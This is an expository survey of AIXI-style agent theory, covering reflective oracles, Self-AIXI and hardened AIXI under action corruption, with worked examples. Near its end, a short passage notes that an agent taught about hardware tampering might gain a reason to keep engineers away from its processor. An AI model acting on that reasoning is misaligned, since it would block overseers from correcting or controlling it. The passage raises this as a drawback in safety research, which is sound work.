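In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein and colleagues proved that some oracle obeys these rules for all programs at once. Their proof was not constructive, so it left open how hard such an oracle would be to compute. Leike and colleagues then showed that one such oracle is limit-computable.

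A reflective oracle is therefore weaker than a halting oracle. For example, if a program prints 1 with probability 0.3, prints 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever, the oracle must answer 1 when $p$ is below 0.3 and 0 when $p$ is above 0.5, but it can give either answer between those values. The oracle divides the missing 0.2 between the two digits, so its answers don't reveal that the program sometimes fails to stop. A program can find the resulting probabilities by trying larger and smaller values of $p$. These probabilities add up to 1, which is convenient for prediction, but an agent that uses them can no longer represent its own death as missing probability.

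Choosing an action takes one query. Suppose the agent has two actions with values $u_0$ and $u_1$ between 0 and 1. It constructs a program that prints 1 with probability

$$\frac{u_1-u_0+1}{2}$$

and asks the oracle whether this exceeds ½. If action 1 is worth 0.62 and action 0 is worth 0.40, the probability is 0.61, so the oracle answers 1 and the agent takes action 1. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly ½ and the agent takes whichever action the oracle picks. The query removes AIXI's difficulty with nearly equal values, since it always returns an answer and a wrong one is possible only when the values tie.

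The agent's own program is just a query to the oracle, so other programs with the same oracle can predict it. Two such agents playing matching pennies each show heads half the time. More generally, these agents play a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player could gain by changing only its own strategy. Fallenstein and colleagues also prove the converse, that every Nash equilibrium of such a game corresponds to some reflective oracle, so the oracle determines which equilibrium the agents play.

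### Agents that can model their equals

*Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* extends this from single games to learning. Its version of Solomonoff's predictor weighs programs that may query a reflective oracle, and the predictor is itself such a program. One possible environment computes which bit the predictor assigns the lower probability and outputs that bit. Even in this environment, the predictor learns that each bit has probability 0.5. Fallenstein and colleagues report a theorem that the predictor's forecasts become perfect in every environment that a program with the oracle can compute.

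*Reflective AIXI* applies the same idea to an agent. The agent's hypotheses include worlds that contain other reflective AIXIs, which ordinary AIXI's mixture has to leave out. If it learns that it is in such a world, it plays roughly a Nash equilibrium. However, it still trusts itself completely. It can represent another agent whose hardware fails, but it assumes that its own later choices will be the ones its rule selects. Wyeth points out that the construction implicitly relies on the fact that an agent is optimal if it picks the best present action and correctly expects to do the same at every later step.

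To learn about another agent, a learner must be able to represent it and have a prior that gives its actual policy positive probability. Game theorists call this condition on the prior a *grain of truth*. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that if every player in an endlessly repeated game satisfies this condition and responds optimally to its beliefs, play approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium. Their result raised the *grain-of-truth problem* of finding a large class of policies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about the class. Until the work on reflective oracles, researchers knew only small examples, such as the list of prisoner's-dilemma policies.

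The solution in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* is the class of policies that programs with a reflective oracle can compute. It contains every computable policy and the Bayes-optimal policy for every lower semicomputable prior over the class. Leike notes in his thesis that the corresponding class of environments also covers any modification of a Bayes-optimal agent that a program with the oracle can compute. A fault that replaced one command in a hundred at random would be such a modification, so the class includes worlds with unreliable optimisers as well as working ones.

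A grain of truth helps an agent predict but doesn't guarantee that it will act well. Like AIXI at the cliff, a Bayes-optimal agent may never test a danger it wrongly believes in. Leike and colleagues therefore turned to *Thompson sampling*, which forces the agent to explore. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. When all players use this method, they converge to approximate Nash equilibria, even in games whose rules they didn't know at the start.

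Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, returned to the problem because the earlier work, in their view, had not fully stated or proved a solution for the ordinary Bayesian players of Kalai and Lehrer. They construct a policy $\zeta$ that belongs to the class and also dominates it, meaning that for every policy $\pi$ in the class there is a constant $c>0$ with

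$$\zeta(a_{1:t}\,\|\,e_{1:t}) \;\ge\; c\,\pi(a_{1:t}\,\|\,e_{1:t})$$

for all histories. This is the inequality that makes the universal mixture a good learner, with the roles of actions and percepts exchanged. An agent that predicts with $\zeta$ will learn any policy in the class, whether another player's or its own.

The construction depends on self-reference. Lower semicomputable weights may sum to less than 1, so the program for $\zeta$ has to rescale its predictions, which requires the probability that the finished $\zeta$ gives to the actions so far. Running itself to find that probability would never end, so the program queries the oracle about itself. Wyeth and colleagues prove that if each player uses $\zeta$ as its belief about the others, Bayesian players of a known, endlessly repeated game eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium.

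This seems to conflict with impossibility results by John Nachbar, who showed that no class of policies can meet all four of a set of plausible requirements. One is that for every randomised policy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic policy that only takes actions to which the randomised one gives at least some fixed probability. The oracle class breaks this requirement. It contains a policy that goes through a list of all the programs and at step $t$ does the opposite of what program number $t$ is more likely to do. Every deterministic policy in the class is on the list, so at some step it takes an action to which the opposing policy gives probability zero. As with program $D$, random answers make the solution possible.

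All of these results assume that every agent uses the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for separate agents, since different reflective oracles can answer the same query differently. They consider the assumption more sensible when an agent is predicting itself. No physical machine has a reflective oracle, though. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor say that real predictors will have to be uncertain about mathematical facts when they predict one another. Their theory of reflective oracles doesn't cover this uncertainty.

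### Self-AIXI

An agent that predicts its own policy had meanwhile appeared for a different reason. Game-playing programs such as MuZero search for good moves, then train a neural network to predict what the search will recommend, so that they need less searching later. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach to its limit with *Self-AIXI*, an agent that searches only over its present action and relies on a prediction of its own behaviour for everything later.

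It has two separate mixtures. One is a mixture $\xi$ over environments, which it updates on percepts as AIXI does. The other is a mixture $\zeta$ over policies, which it updates on its own actions:

$$\zeta(a_t\mid h_{<t})=\sum_{\pi}\omega(\pi\mid h_{<t})\,\pi(a_t\mid h_{<t}),\qquad \omega(\pi\mid h_{1:t})=\omega(\pi\mid h_{<t})\,\frac{\pi(a_t\mid h_{<t})}{\zeta(a_t\mid h_{<t})}.$$

Here $\omega(\pi\mid h_{<t})$ is the weight of policy $\pi$ after history $h_{<t}$. Policies gain weight by predicting the recorded actions, just as environments gain weight by predicting percepts. AIXI has no such update for policies.

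Self-AIXI then chooses the action with the highest value of

$$Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h_{<t},a_t)=\sum_{e_t}\xi(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)\,\big[r_t+\gamma V^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h_{1:t})\big],$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards and $V^{\zeta}_{\xi}$ is the expected reward from then on if $\zeta$ supplies the actions. Self-AIXI thus takes one maximum, over the present action, and averages over the later ones.

For the robot cleaner in the doorway, going forward is worth $1.2+5q$ and reversing is worth 4, where $q$ is the probability that the cleaner later sends the better of two commands. AIXI sets $q=1$, whereas Self-AIXI calculates $q$ from $\zeta$. Suppose $\zeta$ contains only two policies with equal weight, a reliable one that always sends the better command and an erratic one that picks at random. Then $q=0.75$, going forward is worth 4.95, and the cleaner goes forward. But if its record contains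 even one command that the reliable policy would never have sent, only the erratic policy remains possible. Then $q$ falls to 0.5, going forward is worth 3.7, and the cleaner reverses.

In these figures, the weights stay fixed while the cleaner compares its two commands. Wyeth says that Catt and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the agent should first update $\zeta$ on the command it is considering, though he thinks they meant it to. The reliable policy would send "forward", while the erratic policy sends it half the time, so updating on it would raise the reliable policy's weight from ½ to ⅔. That would make $q$ about 0.83 and the value of going forward about 5.4. The cleaner's choice stays the same here, but if the values were closer, it could depend on whether the agent updates first.

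Catt and colleagues compared computable approximations of Self-AIXI and AIXI in five small environments. The Self-AIXI approximation earned more reward in three and did equally well in the other two. These results support self-prediction as a substitute for search. They provide little evidence about how Self-AIXI handles faults, which it wasn't designed to address. Wyeth thinks Self-AIXI doesn't make much sense as a theory of embedded agency.

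### What the convergence theorem assumes

The main theorem about Self-AIXI compares it with AIXI. Let $\pi_S$ be Self-AIXI's policy, and let $V^*_\xi$ be the value of the best policy under $\xi$, which is AIXI's. Under two assumptions, for every environment $\mu$ in the class,

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_S}_{\mu}\big[V^*_{\xi}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi_S}_{\xi}(h_{<t})\big]\to 0 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty.$$

Self-AIXI's expected reward approaches AIXI's on the histories that Self-AIXI produces, when both are calculated using the beliefs in $\xi$. The theorem doesn't guarantee that either agent does well in the true environment.

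The proof first assumes that $\pi_S$ is one of the policies in the mixture, which means that $\zeta$ learns to predict it. Once the prediction is accurate, the action Self-AIXI picks is worth hardly more than the action $\zeta$ expected, so there is little left to gain by improving a single step. The last part of the proof uses the other assumption to show that an agent with little to gain from improving any single step also has little to gain from a better long-term plan.

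Wyeth's first criticism is that Catt and colleagues never exhibit a class of policies that contains $\pi_S$. They acknowledge this and leave it to future work. They note that for environments, one can add the mixture to the class and rescale the weights, and they hope to treat policies in a similar way. This is harder for policies because adding $\pi_S$ to the class changes $\zeta$, which changes the action values and may change which action is best. The agent defined by the new mixture may then differ from the policy that was added. One also cannot expect a universal class to contain $\pi_S$ already, because choosing the best action is typically harder to compute than anything in the mixture.

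Reflective oracles solve this problem. Wyeth and colleagues let $\zeta$ be their dominant policy and $\xi$ a dominant environment in the class that programs with the same oracle can compute. Such a program can then estimate the action values to any desired precision and find the best action with one oracle query per comparison, leaving ties to the oracle. The class therefore contains a version of $\pi_S$, which must be randomised because the oracle breaks ties at random. Little computability is lost, since $\pi_S$ is limit-computable if the oracle is.

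The other assumption is a condition that Catt and colleagues call "sensible off-policy" and that Wyeth calls "reasonable off-policy". Let $\Delta(h)$ be the amount by which the value of the agent's policy falls short of the best possible value after history $h$. The condition is that, from some time on,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a}\sum_{e}\xi(e\mid ha)\,\Delta(hae)\Big]\;\le\;(1+\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(hae)\big],\qquad 1+\alpha<\frac{1}{\gamma}.$$

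The expectation on the right uses the action the agent takes, while the one on the left uses whichever action would leave the agent furthest from the best possible value. If the condition holds and improving any single step would gain less than $\beta$, the total shortfall is less than $\beta/(1-\gamma(1+\alpha))$. With $\gamma=0.9$, $\alpha=0.05$ and $\beta=0.01$, that bound is about 0.18, and it goes to zero as $\beta$ does.

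The condition is very demanding. The shortfall after the worst action may exceed the shortfall after the agent's own action by at most 11 per cent when $\gamma=0.9$, and by about 1 per cent when $\gamma=0.99$. Suppose the expected shortfall is 0.02 after the action the agent takes and 0.30 after one it never tries. The second is 15 times the first, far above either limit.

Wyeth's second criticism is that the condition is inscrutable and "essentially assumes the conclusion". The theorem is meant to show that the agent comes to act almost optimally, but the condition requires the agent to act almost as well after actions it never takes as after those it does take. Self-prediction does not guarantee this, because $\zeta$ learns only from what the agent has done. An agent that has never jumped into the water may doubt that it would swim if it did, and so never leave its island.

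Catt and colleagues conjecture that the condition holds except in some exotic classes. Wyeth and colleagues don't address it in their repair, and they note that nobody has shown it to hold for any combination of policy and environment classes.

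## Action corruption defined, and an AIXI that recomputes its past choices

Self-AIXI can learn from its own mistakes because it assigns probabilities to its actions. In 2024 Wyeth described an agent that learns from its mistakes without predicting its actions. At every step, this agent works out what it would have chosen at each earlier step and treats any difference between that choice and what followed as a fact about the world. Wyeth credits the idea to himself and Hutter, and later named the agent *hardened AIXI*, after the hardening of electronics against radiation.

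The idea grew out of a disagreement between Wyeth and Hutter about the anvil. People who see that electrodes in a brain can change someone's behaviour conclude that thinking is physical, and Wyeth wanted to know whether the same experiment would teach AIXI this too. The answer depends on what AIXI does off-policy. Its definition leaves that open, and Wyeth and Hutter had different rules in mind.

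### A friend who held the controller

Naive AIXI accepts the record as it stands and plans as well as possible from there:

$$\pi^{N}(h_{<t}) = \arg\max_{a_t} V^{*}_{\xi}(h_{<t}a_t),$$

where $V^*_\xi$ is the highest expected reward obtainable from step $t$ onwards, given the recorded history and the next action.

Wyeth compares this agent to someone in an armchair watching a "dumb friend" play a video game badly. She sees the screen and the buttons he presses, so she learns how the game works from his mistakes. But those mistakes give her no reason to expect to make her own when he hands her the controller. If electrodes in its computer made naive AIXI choose badly, it would likewise treat those choices as someone else's.

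A change to Soares's Heating Up game would expose this weakness. In one version, the robot faces a box of prizes that destroys itself if its thermometer detects too much heat. Wyeth suggests that the heat should instead disrupt the robot's hardware, so that it makes decisions it did not intend. Samuel Alexander offered him a simpler case, in which a robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its computer. Naive AIXI would never learn to stay out of those rooms. Wyeth writes that it would keep going back, planning to "just behave properly" this time.

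An example with invented numbers shows why. On each trip, the robot can take a detour for a certain reward of 0.8, or enter a radioactive room and issue one command there. In the room, the robot gets a reward of 1 if the computer executes "work" and 0 if it executes "halt". Radiation turns 40 per cent of "work" commands into "halt" but does not change "halt" commands.

This is a case of action corruption, where the executed action $a'$ can differ from the intended action $a$. A corruption function $f$ gives the probability of each executed action, given the intended one and the history so far. In the room, $f(\text{halt}\mid\text{work})=0.4$ and $f(\text{work}\mid\text{work})=0.6$. Everywhere else, the two actions are always the same.

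Suppose that rubble blocks the detour for the first ten trips, so the robot has to enter the room. It intends "work" every time, and the computer executes "work" six times. Naive AIXI's record contains the executed commands:

| What happened | Trips | Command the robot intended | Command in naive AIXI's record | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 6 | work | work | 1 |
| Radiation changed the command | 4 | work | halt | 0 |

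Let the agent consider just two programs, with equal weight at the start. Under the "reliable" program, "work" always pays 1. Under the "unreliable" program, "work" pays 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0. Both agree that "halt" pays 0. The reliable program gives the rewards in the record probability 1, because every "work" earned 1 and every "halt" earned 0. The unreliable one gives them probability $0.6^6\approx 0.047$. The reliable program therefore ends up about 21 times as heavy, and the agent values "work" at

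$$0.955\times 1 + 0.045\times 0.6 \approx 0.98.$$

When the detour reopens, naive AIXI compares 0.98 with 0.8 and goes into the room, where it will earn 0.6 on average. Later trips don't correct the mistake. Each "work" that goes through is further evidence for the reliable program, and each fault is recorded as a "halt" with no reward, which both programs predict. The estimate for the room approaches 1, while the robot earns an average of 0.2 points less per trip than it would on the detour.

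### Recomputing the past

The second rule uses the fact that the definition does settle what AIXI does after any sequence of percepts, as long as its past actions were its own choices. Fix one AIXI policy $\pi$ that never randomises, which requires some consistent way of breaking ties between equally good actions. Given the percepts $e_1, e_2, \ldots$, define the recomputed actions one after another by

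$$a^*_t = \pi(a^*_1e_1a^*_2e_2\ldots a^*_{t-1}e_{t-1}).$$

The first action, $a^*_1$, is the one AIXI takes with no history. The second is the one it takes after $a^*_1$ and the percept it actually received, and so on up to the present. These histories contain only actions that AIXI would have taken, so the open part of the definition is never needed.

Hardened AIXI is the policy that takes the recomputed action, whatever the record contains:

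$$\pi^{H}(a'_1e_1\ldots a'_{t-1}e_{t-1}) = \pi(a^*_1e_1\ldots a^*_{t-1}e_{t-1}) = a^*_t.$$

Hardened AIXI uses its memory of percepts but ignores its memory of actions, recomputing them instead. Wyeth compares the construction to the "reality check transformation" of Alexander and colleagues. Orseau and Ring had also proposed recomputing past choices, but to detect an environment that rewrites the agent's memory. Their agent compares the recomputed actions with the remembered ones, whereas hardened AIXI replaces the remembered actions with the recomputed ones.

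In the robot's case, recomputation returns "work" for all ten trips, since "work" is the better command under both programs. Hardened AIXI therefore reasons from ten "work" commands, of which six earned 1 and four earned 0. The reliable program gives zero probability to a "work" command earning 0, so the first such trip eliminates it and leaves only the unreliable program. Under that program, intending to work in the room is worth 0.6, less than the 0.8 from the detour, so hardened AIXI takes the detour.

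The conclusion would take longer to reach with more programs in the mixture, but the agents would still differ because they treat the rewards as evidence about different things. Naive AIXI learns what reward follows when the computer executes "work", which is always 1, while hardened AIXI learns what reward follows when it decides to work. A planner needs the second figure because it controls only its decisions.

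The same reasoning lets hardened AIXI recover from faults that naive AIXI cannot. Suppose a wiring error swaps "left" and "right", and only moving right brings reward. Naive AIXI sends "right", sees "left" in its record, and correctly learns that "left" brings no reward, so it keeps sending "right" and moving left. Hardened AIXI learns that sending "right" brings no reward, and once it tries "left", it learns to send that instead.

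A log of the commands the processor selected would work as well as recomputing them, as long as no fault affected the log. Langlois and Everitt point out the same remedy for Q-learning. Recomputation needs no log but takes more computation. Wyeth argues that hardened AIXI, like the original, is still limit-computable if it may choose any action within a small margin of the best. Once the approximation has settled on the first action, it can settle on the second, and so on. At step $t$ the process takes roughly $t$ times as long.

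### Corruption as a feature of the game

Wyeth's theorem makes the comparison exact for any environment and any corruption function. It needs two definitions. Write $h'$ for the history of executed actions and percepts, $a'_1e_1a'_2e_2\ldots$, and let $\pi$ now stand for any policy. The corrupted policy $f\circ\pi$ describes what the agent does as seen from outside:

$$(f\circ\pi)(a'_t\mid h'_{<t}) = \sum_{a_t} f(a'_t\mid h'_{<t},a_t)\;\pi(a_t\mid h'_{<t}).$$

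It adds up the probabilities of every way the executed action could have come about. A robot that always intends "work" in the radioactive room executes it with probability 0.6. One that intends "work" half the time and "halt" the other half executes "work" with probability $0.5\times 0.6 = 0.3$.

The second definition assigns the fault to the world. Given an environment $\mu$, the extended environment $\mu_f$ takes the intended actions as its input, corrupts them, passes the result to $\mu$, and returns $\mu$'s percepts:

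$$\mu_f(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) = \sum_{a'_{1:t}} \mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:t})\prod_{i=1}^{t} f(a'_i\mid h'_{<i},a_i).$$

In the video-game comparison, the friend now sits in another room and sometimes hacks into the console to change the player's moves. To the player, this is just another feature of the game. If $\mu$ and $f$ are computable, then $\mu_f$ is an ordinary member of AIXI's mixture. The definition also covers a friend who grabs the controller, as long as the player's actions are defined as her thumb movements rather than the button presses.

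Hutter's framework already treats a slipping wheel as part of the environment, because the wheel slips after the agent issues its command. Hardened AIXI moves the boundary inwards, so that the environment includes everything after the decision, even the register that stores the command and the processor's output stage.

### The equivalence theorem

From here on, $\pi$ is again the fixed AIXI policy. As before, a superscript marks the policy that acts in an environment, so $\mu^{\pi}(h)$ is the probability that $\pi$ and $\mu$ together produce the history $h$. Wyeth's theorem is that for every sequence of percepts $e_{1:t}$,

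$$\sum_{a'_{1:t}} \mu^{\,f\circ\pi^{H}}(a'_1e_1\ldots a'_te_t) \;=\; (\mu_f)^{\pi}(a^*_1e_1\ldots a^*_te_t).$$

The left side describes hardened AIXI acting in $\mu$ while $f$ corrupts its actions. The sum is the probability that it receives these percepts, whatever actions were executed. The right side describes AIXI acting in $\mu_f$, where nothing alters its actions, and gives the same probability of receiving the same percepts.

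The proof starts with a single history of executed actions and percepts. Its probability is the environment's factor times the corrupted policy's factor at each step:

$$\mu^{\,f\circ\pi^{H}}(h'_{1:t}) = \mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:t})\prod_{i=1}^{t}(f\circ\pi^{H})(a'_i\mid h'_{<i}).$$

Next, put in the definition of the corrupted policy:

$$= \mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:t})\prod_{i=1}^{t}\sum_{a_i} f(a'_i\mid h'_{<i},a_i)\;\pi^{H}(a_i\mid h'_{<i}).$$

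Hardened AIXI intends $a^*_i$ with probability 1 and every other action with probability 0, so each inner sum has only one term left:

$$= \mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:t})\prod_{i=1}^{t} f(a'_i\mid h'_{<i},a^*_i).$$

Now add up both sides over all sequences of executed actions. The right-hand side becomes the definition of the extended environment, with the recomputed actions as its input:

$$\sum_{a'_{1:t}}\mu^{\,f\circ\pi^{H}}(h'_{1:t}) = \mu_f(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a^*_{1:t}).$$

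AIXI's policy is deterministic and takes the actions $a^*_1,\ldots,a^*_t$ when it receives these percepts, so its factors are all 1. The last expression therefore equals $(\mu_f)^{\pi}(a^*_1e_1\ldots a^*_te_t)$, which completes the proof.

The important step is the third, which holds because the recomputed actions depend only on the percepts and so are the same for every sequence of executed actions in the sum. The step fails for naive AIXI, whose next intended action depends on the recorded actions and could therefore differ between terms of the sum.

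We can check this equation with the radioactive room. If the agent intends "work" on two visits and receives reward 1 and then 0, the executed commands must have been "work" and then "halt", so the left side is $0.6\times 0.4=0.24$. On the right side, $\mu_f$ gives reward 1 for "work" with probability 0.6 and reward 0 with probability 0.4, so the product is also 0.24.

Rewards are part of the percepts, so equal probabilities for the percepts mean equal expected rewards:

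$$V^{\,f\circ\pi^{H}}_{\mu} = V^{\,\pi}_{\mu_f}.$$

Hardened AIXI on faulty hardware gets the same reward, on average, as AIXI would get on perfect hardware if the same faults were part of the environment. Wyeth takes this to mean that hardened AIXI deals optimally with any computable corruption.

### An agent that can see itself act

Ignoring the recorded actions discards information that sometimes matters. Suppose that executing "work" fills a canister that the robot cannot see. Outside the room, where its commands are reliable, the robot has to declare the canister full or empty, and a correct declaration earns a reward of 1. Naive AIXI's record shows which command the computer executed, so it always declares correctly. Hardened AIXI can use only the fact that it intended "work", so its best declaration is "full", which is right 60 per cent of the time.

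The theorem still holds in this case, since AIXI in $\mu_f$ wouldn't know what was in the canister either. But naive AIXI gets more reward than both, so "optimal" has to mean optimal for an agent without access to the executed actions.

Wyeth's solution is to put the executed actions into the percepts. People see their hands move and hear themselves speak, and a robot with a camera can watch its own arm. Let $\mathrm{im}(a')$ be the image of the executed action, and assume that every percept contains this image and that the action can be read off from it without error. Each sequence of percepts then fits only one sequence of executed actions. All the other terms in the theorem's sum are zero, which leaves

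$$\mu^{\,f\circ\pi^{H}}(h'_{1:t}) = (\mu_f)^{\pi}(a^*_1e_1\ldots a^*_te_t),$$

where $h'_{1:t}$ contains the actions visible in the percepts. This is Wyeth's corollary.

A robot with such a camera knows which command took effect as well as which one it intended. It declares the canister correctly every time. It also has an easier time learning about its faults, because the probability of the next percept in $\mu_f$ now splits into two factors:

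$$f(a'_t\mid h'_{<t},a^*_t)\;\times\;\mu(e_t\mid h'_{<t}a'_t).$$

One factor concerns how often the robot's decisions are carried out, and the other concerns how the world responds to the executed action. Without the camera, the robot may not be able to tell whether a command failed or was carried out but earned no reward.

### Believing in free will at the right times

Wyeth claims that hardened AIXI believes it has free will exactly when it actually has it. He uses "free will" to mean that the agent's decisions determine what it does. The arm in the camera image moves as the recomputed action requires when nobody interferes with the agent's computer, but often fails to when an electrode is active.

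The same physical laws govern the electrode and the undisturbed processor, so the agent might explain both cases by physics and conclude that its choices never matter, as Christiano argued with his Model 2. Wyeth replies that physics alone predicts the agent's actions less well than an explanation that uses its choices. Hardened AIXI receives its own recomputed choice as an input, with certainty. A program that ignored this input would have to derive the choice from the physics of the hardware, and no program in the mixture can do that reliably for AIXI.

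Suppose the agent has watched 50 ordinary movements of its arm and 10 under the electrode, and a physical model of the hardware assigns each observed movement a probability of 0.9. A program in which the agent's choice always controls the arm assigns each movement seen under the electrode a probability of only 0.01.

| Program | Probability of 50 ordinary movements | Probability of 10 under the electrode | Both together |
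|---|---|---|---|
| The choice always moves the arm | 1 | $10^{-20}$ | $10^{-20}$ |
| Physics moves the arm, whatever the choice | 0.005 | 0.35 | 0.0018 |
| The choice moves the arm unless the electrode is on | 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The third program predicts 194 times better than the second, which offsets about seven extra bits of length, and its lead grows with every further ordinary movement. Wyeth relies here on the breadth of AIXI's mixture, which should give reasonable weight to any rule that people can easily describe, including one for when to trust the choice and when to trust the physics. He thinks most of the argument would apply to any Bayesian agent.

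AIXI can learn whether its outputs affect the world, but it assumes that it will send the outputs it chooses. Hardened AIXI treats a flipped bit in the output register as one of the ways its decision can fail to affect the world, so it can learn how often that happens.

"Exactly when" is too strong, though, because the theorem concerns percepts and rewards and has no term for beliefs. AIXI's predictions converge to the truth only along the actions it takes, so hardened AIXI could be wrong about its reliability in a room it has never entered. It could also miss a fault that changed nothing it could perceive. Hardened AIXI also keeps some of AIXI's self-trust. Its planning formula still takes a maximum over later decisions, so it learns to doubt whether its decisions will be carried out but never doubts that it will decide as its rule requires.

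### Human decisions as a comparison

Wyeth thinks people may resemble hardened AIXI more than naive AIXI. We remember our movements and words, but we perceive these, so they belong with the percepts both agents keep. A separate record of actions would have to contain something that comes before them, perhaps the conscious decision. Wyeth mentions experiments in which researchers predicted people's decisions before those people were aware of them. He suggests that memory may store only the images of our actions, and that we reconstruct the decision when we look back. He says the argument is far from rigorous.

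The best-known experiments of this kind are Benjamin Libet's, from the 1980s. His participants moved a hand whenever they liked while watching a rotating dot, then reported where the dot had been when they first felt the urge to move. *Action fluency and conscious intention* (Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard, 2026) says the reported urge came about 200 milliseconds before the movement. The readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity in the brain, began about 300 milliseconds before the urge. Libet concluded that the brain may begin voluntary actions unconsciously.

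Researchers now dispute what the build-up means. It may come from random fluctuations that trigger a movement when they cross a threshold. Averaging the recordings backwards from the movement would make such fluctuations look like a steady rise, even if no decision marked its beginning. In *Probing for intentions*, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) interrupted participants with a tone and asked whether they had been preparing to move. After excluding trials in which people could no longer stop themselves, they found that the build-up before the tone was unrelated to the answers. Huang and colleagues, however, interrupted people who were typing words from a category such as animals, and found that activity resembling the readiness potential was stronger before tones that interrupted a conscious intention. These intentions appeared more than a second before the estimated start of typing.

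The later findings don't support a confident claim that brain activity reveals a decision before the person is aware of it. The readiness potential doesn't identify a final decision either. *Free will beyond confusion* points out that Libet himself took it to mark only the initiation of a movement, which a person may still not carry out. Huang and colleagues also report a different criticism of Libet's method, that the movement itself may bias people's later reports of when they intended it. This fits with reconstruction and so gives Wyeth's suggestion about memory some support, but it is weak evidence about how memory represents decisions, and the mathematics doesn't depend on it.

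### Teaching self-protection by harmless tampering

If hardened AIXI can learn that its hardware sometimes fails, engineers might teach it to protect that hardware. Wyeth proposes doing this before giving it powerful actuators. The engineers would let it collect data about the outside world while they interfere with its computer in small, reversible ways. For example, it would see that a magnet near the processor makes its arm do things it did not decide to do.

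Bensinger had objected to a similar proposal, arguing that AIXI would treat such lessons as facts about arms. Hardened AIXI treats them as facts about what happens between its decision and the arm, which is where an anvil would do its damage.

Wyeth's argument from magnets to anvils relies on simplicity. As the lessons accumulate, the agent gives more weight to extended environments $\mu_f$ in which $\mu$ contains the physics of the outside world and $f$ applies the same physics to the computer. Such an $f$ takes few additional bits to describe because $\mu$ already contains the physics. If magnets and heat disturb the processor as they disturb other electronics, the simplest guess is that an anvil will also damage the processor as it would damage other electronics. The agent would then expect permanent corruption after the anvil, possibly with no further reward.

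Take the cleaner at the stairwell, which valued staying on the landing at 100 and the fall at 105.5 because it expected to keep control afterwards. Suppose that tampering has left it with two programs. In one, the fall ruins the processor and all reward ends. The other is the same except for a special rule that exempts the processor from damage by falls. If that rule costs 6 bits, the second program has probability 1/65, and going over the edge is worth

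$$\tfrac{1}{65}\times 105.5 \approx 1.6.$$

The cleaner stays where it is, even though it has never seen its processor break. The figure of 6 bits is invented, but the lessons plausibly change which program needs the extra rule. Before the tampering, a program in which falls ruin the agent's control had to include something the agent had never observed. Afterwards, a program needs additional code to exempt falls.

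Hardened AIXI believes that its decisions take effect only while the processor is intact. That is enough for this purpose, even though the agent still doesn't believe that its decisions come from the processor. Wyeth cautions that the argument is solid only for a very good physical approximation of AIXI, and that the engineers have to keep the agent from harming itself until it knows enough. He expects that a real system would also need a few other techniques.

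The lessons also have a drawback, because an agent that learns how interference with its hardware reduces its reward also learns that people interfere with its hardware. Hardened AIXI could then have a reason to keep the engineers away from its processor, like some of the simpler learners that Langlois and Everitt studied.

### Performance equal to AIXI's

Wyeth's theorem is weaker than his interpretation of it, that hardened AIXI handles corruption optimally. The proof uses only the fact that the policy is deterministic, and Wyeth notes that the theorem holds for any deterministic policy paired with its own recomputed actions. It therefore holds for a robot that always intends "halt". If that robot is hardened and run on faulty hardware in $\mu$, it earns exactly what it would earn in $\mu_f$, which is nothing in the radioactive room. Recomputation preserves the policy's competence in the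 extended environment but does not increase it.

The result is therefore only as good as AIXI's own performance in $\mu_f$, and AIXI's guarantees are weaker than its reputation suggests. *From AGI to ASI* explains that no agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior, but that AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every environment. Leike and Hutter cite a proof by Orseau that in some computable environments AIXI's behaviour never approaches the best possible. AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

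The robot could run into this limit after it switches to the detour. Suppose engineers then install lead shielding, so that "work" in the room now yields a reward of 1 every time. Hardened AIXI can find out only by going back in. If it considers the repair unlikely enough, it will keep taking the detour forever and lose 0.2 points per trip. Naive AIXI, which never stopped going in, now collects the full reward. Adding extra exploration to AIXI, which Leike and Hutter mention as a remedy for bad priors, would let the robot discover the repair, but it would also send the robot into rooms that are still radioactive.

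The theorem also doesn't cover interference that depends on the whole policy, as in Langlois and Everitt's three-armed task, because $f$ depends only on the intended action and the history.

### Faults that reach the recomputation

In Wyeth's model, the corruption happens after the decision. The percepts in memory are correct, and the code that recomputes the past is intact and always returns the action that the agent intended at the time. But a real radiation particle that can flip a bit in the output register can also flip one in the memory or the program.

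A single false percept can make several recomputed actions wrong, because each one depends on the whole history before it. Suppose the robot enters the room when a warning light is green and takes the detour when it is red. On trip 3 the light was green, and the robot entered and earned 0. Later a memory fault changes the stored colour to red. Recomputation now returns "detour" for trip 3, so the agent concludes that it decided to take the detour but ended up in the room and earned 0. It will look for an explanation in the steering, which is working correctly. Some of the recomputed actions after trip 3 may also be wrong, because they depend on the altered history.

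Damage to the code is worse, because an altered policy recomputes past choices by its own standards and may classify the original policy's sound decisions as errors. Orseau and Ring had already run into this problem. Hardened AIXI protects against faults in one part of the machine only if the other parts work.

### Approximations and computing power

A deliberate change to the agent's program can produce a similar confusion. Any physical version of AIXI would only approximate its choices, and more computing power would improve the approximation. But the improved agent recomputes its old choices with its new abilities, and where the answers differ from the actions it took, those actions look corrupted to it.

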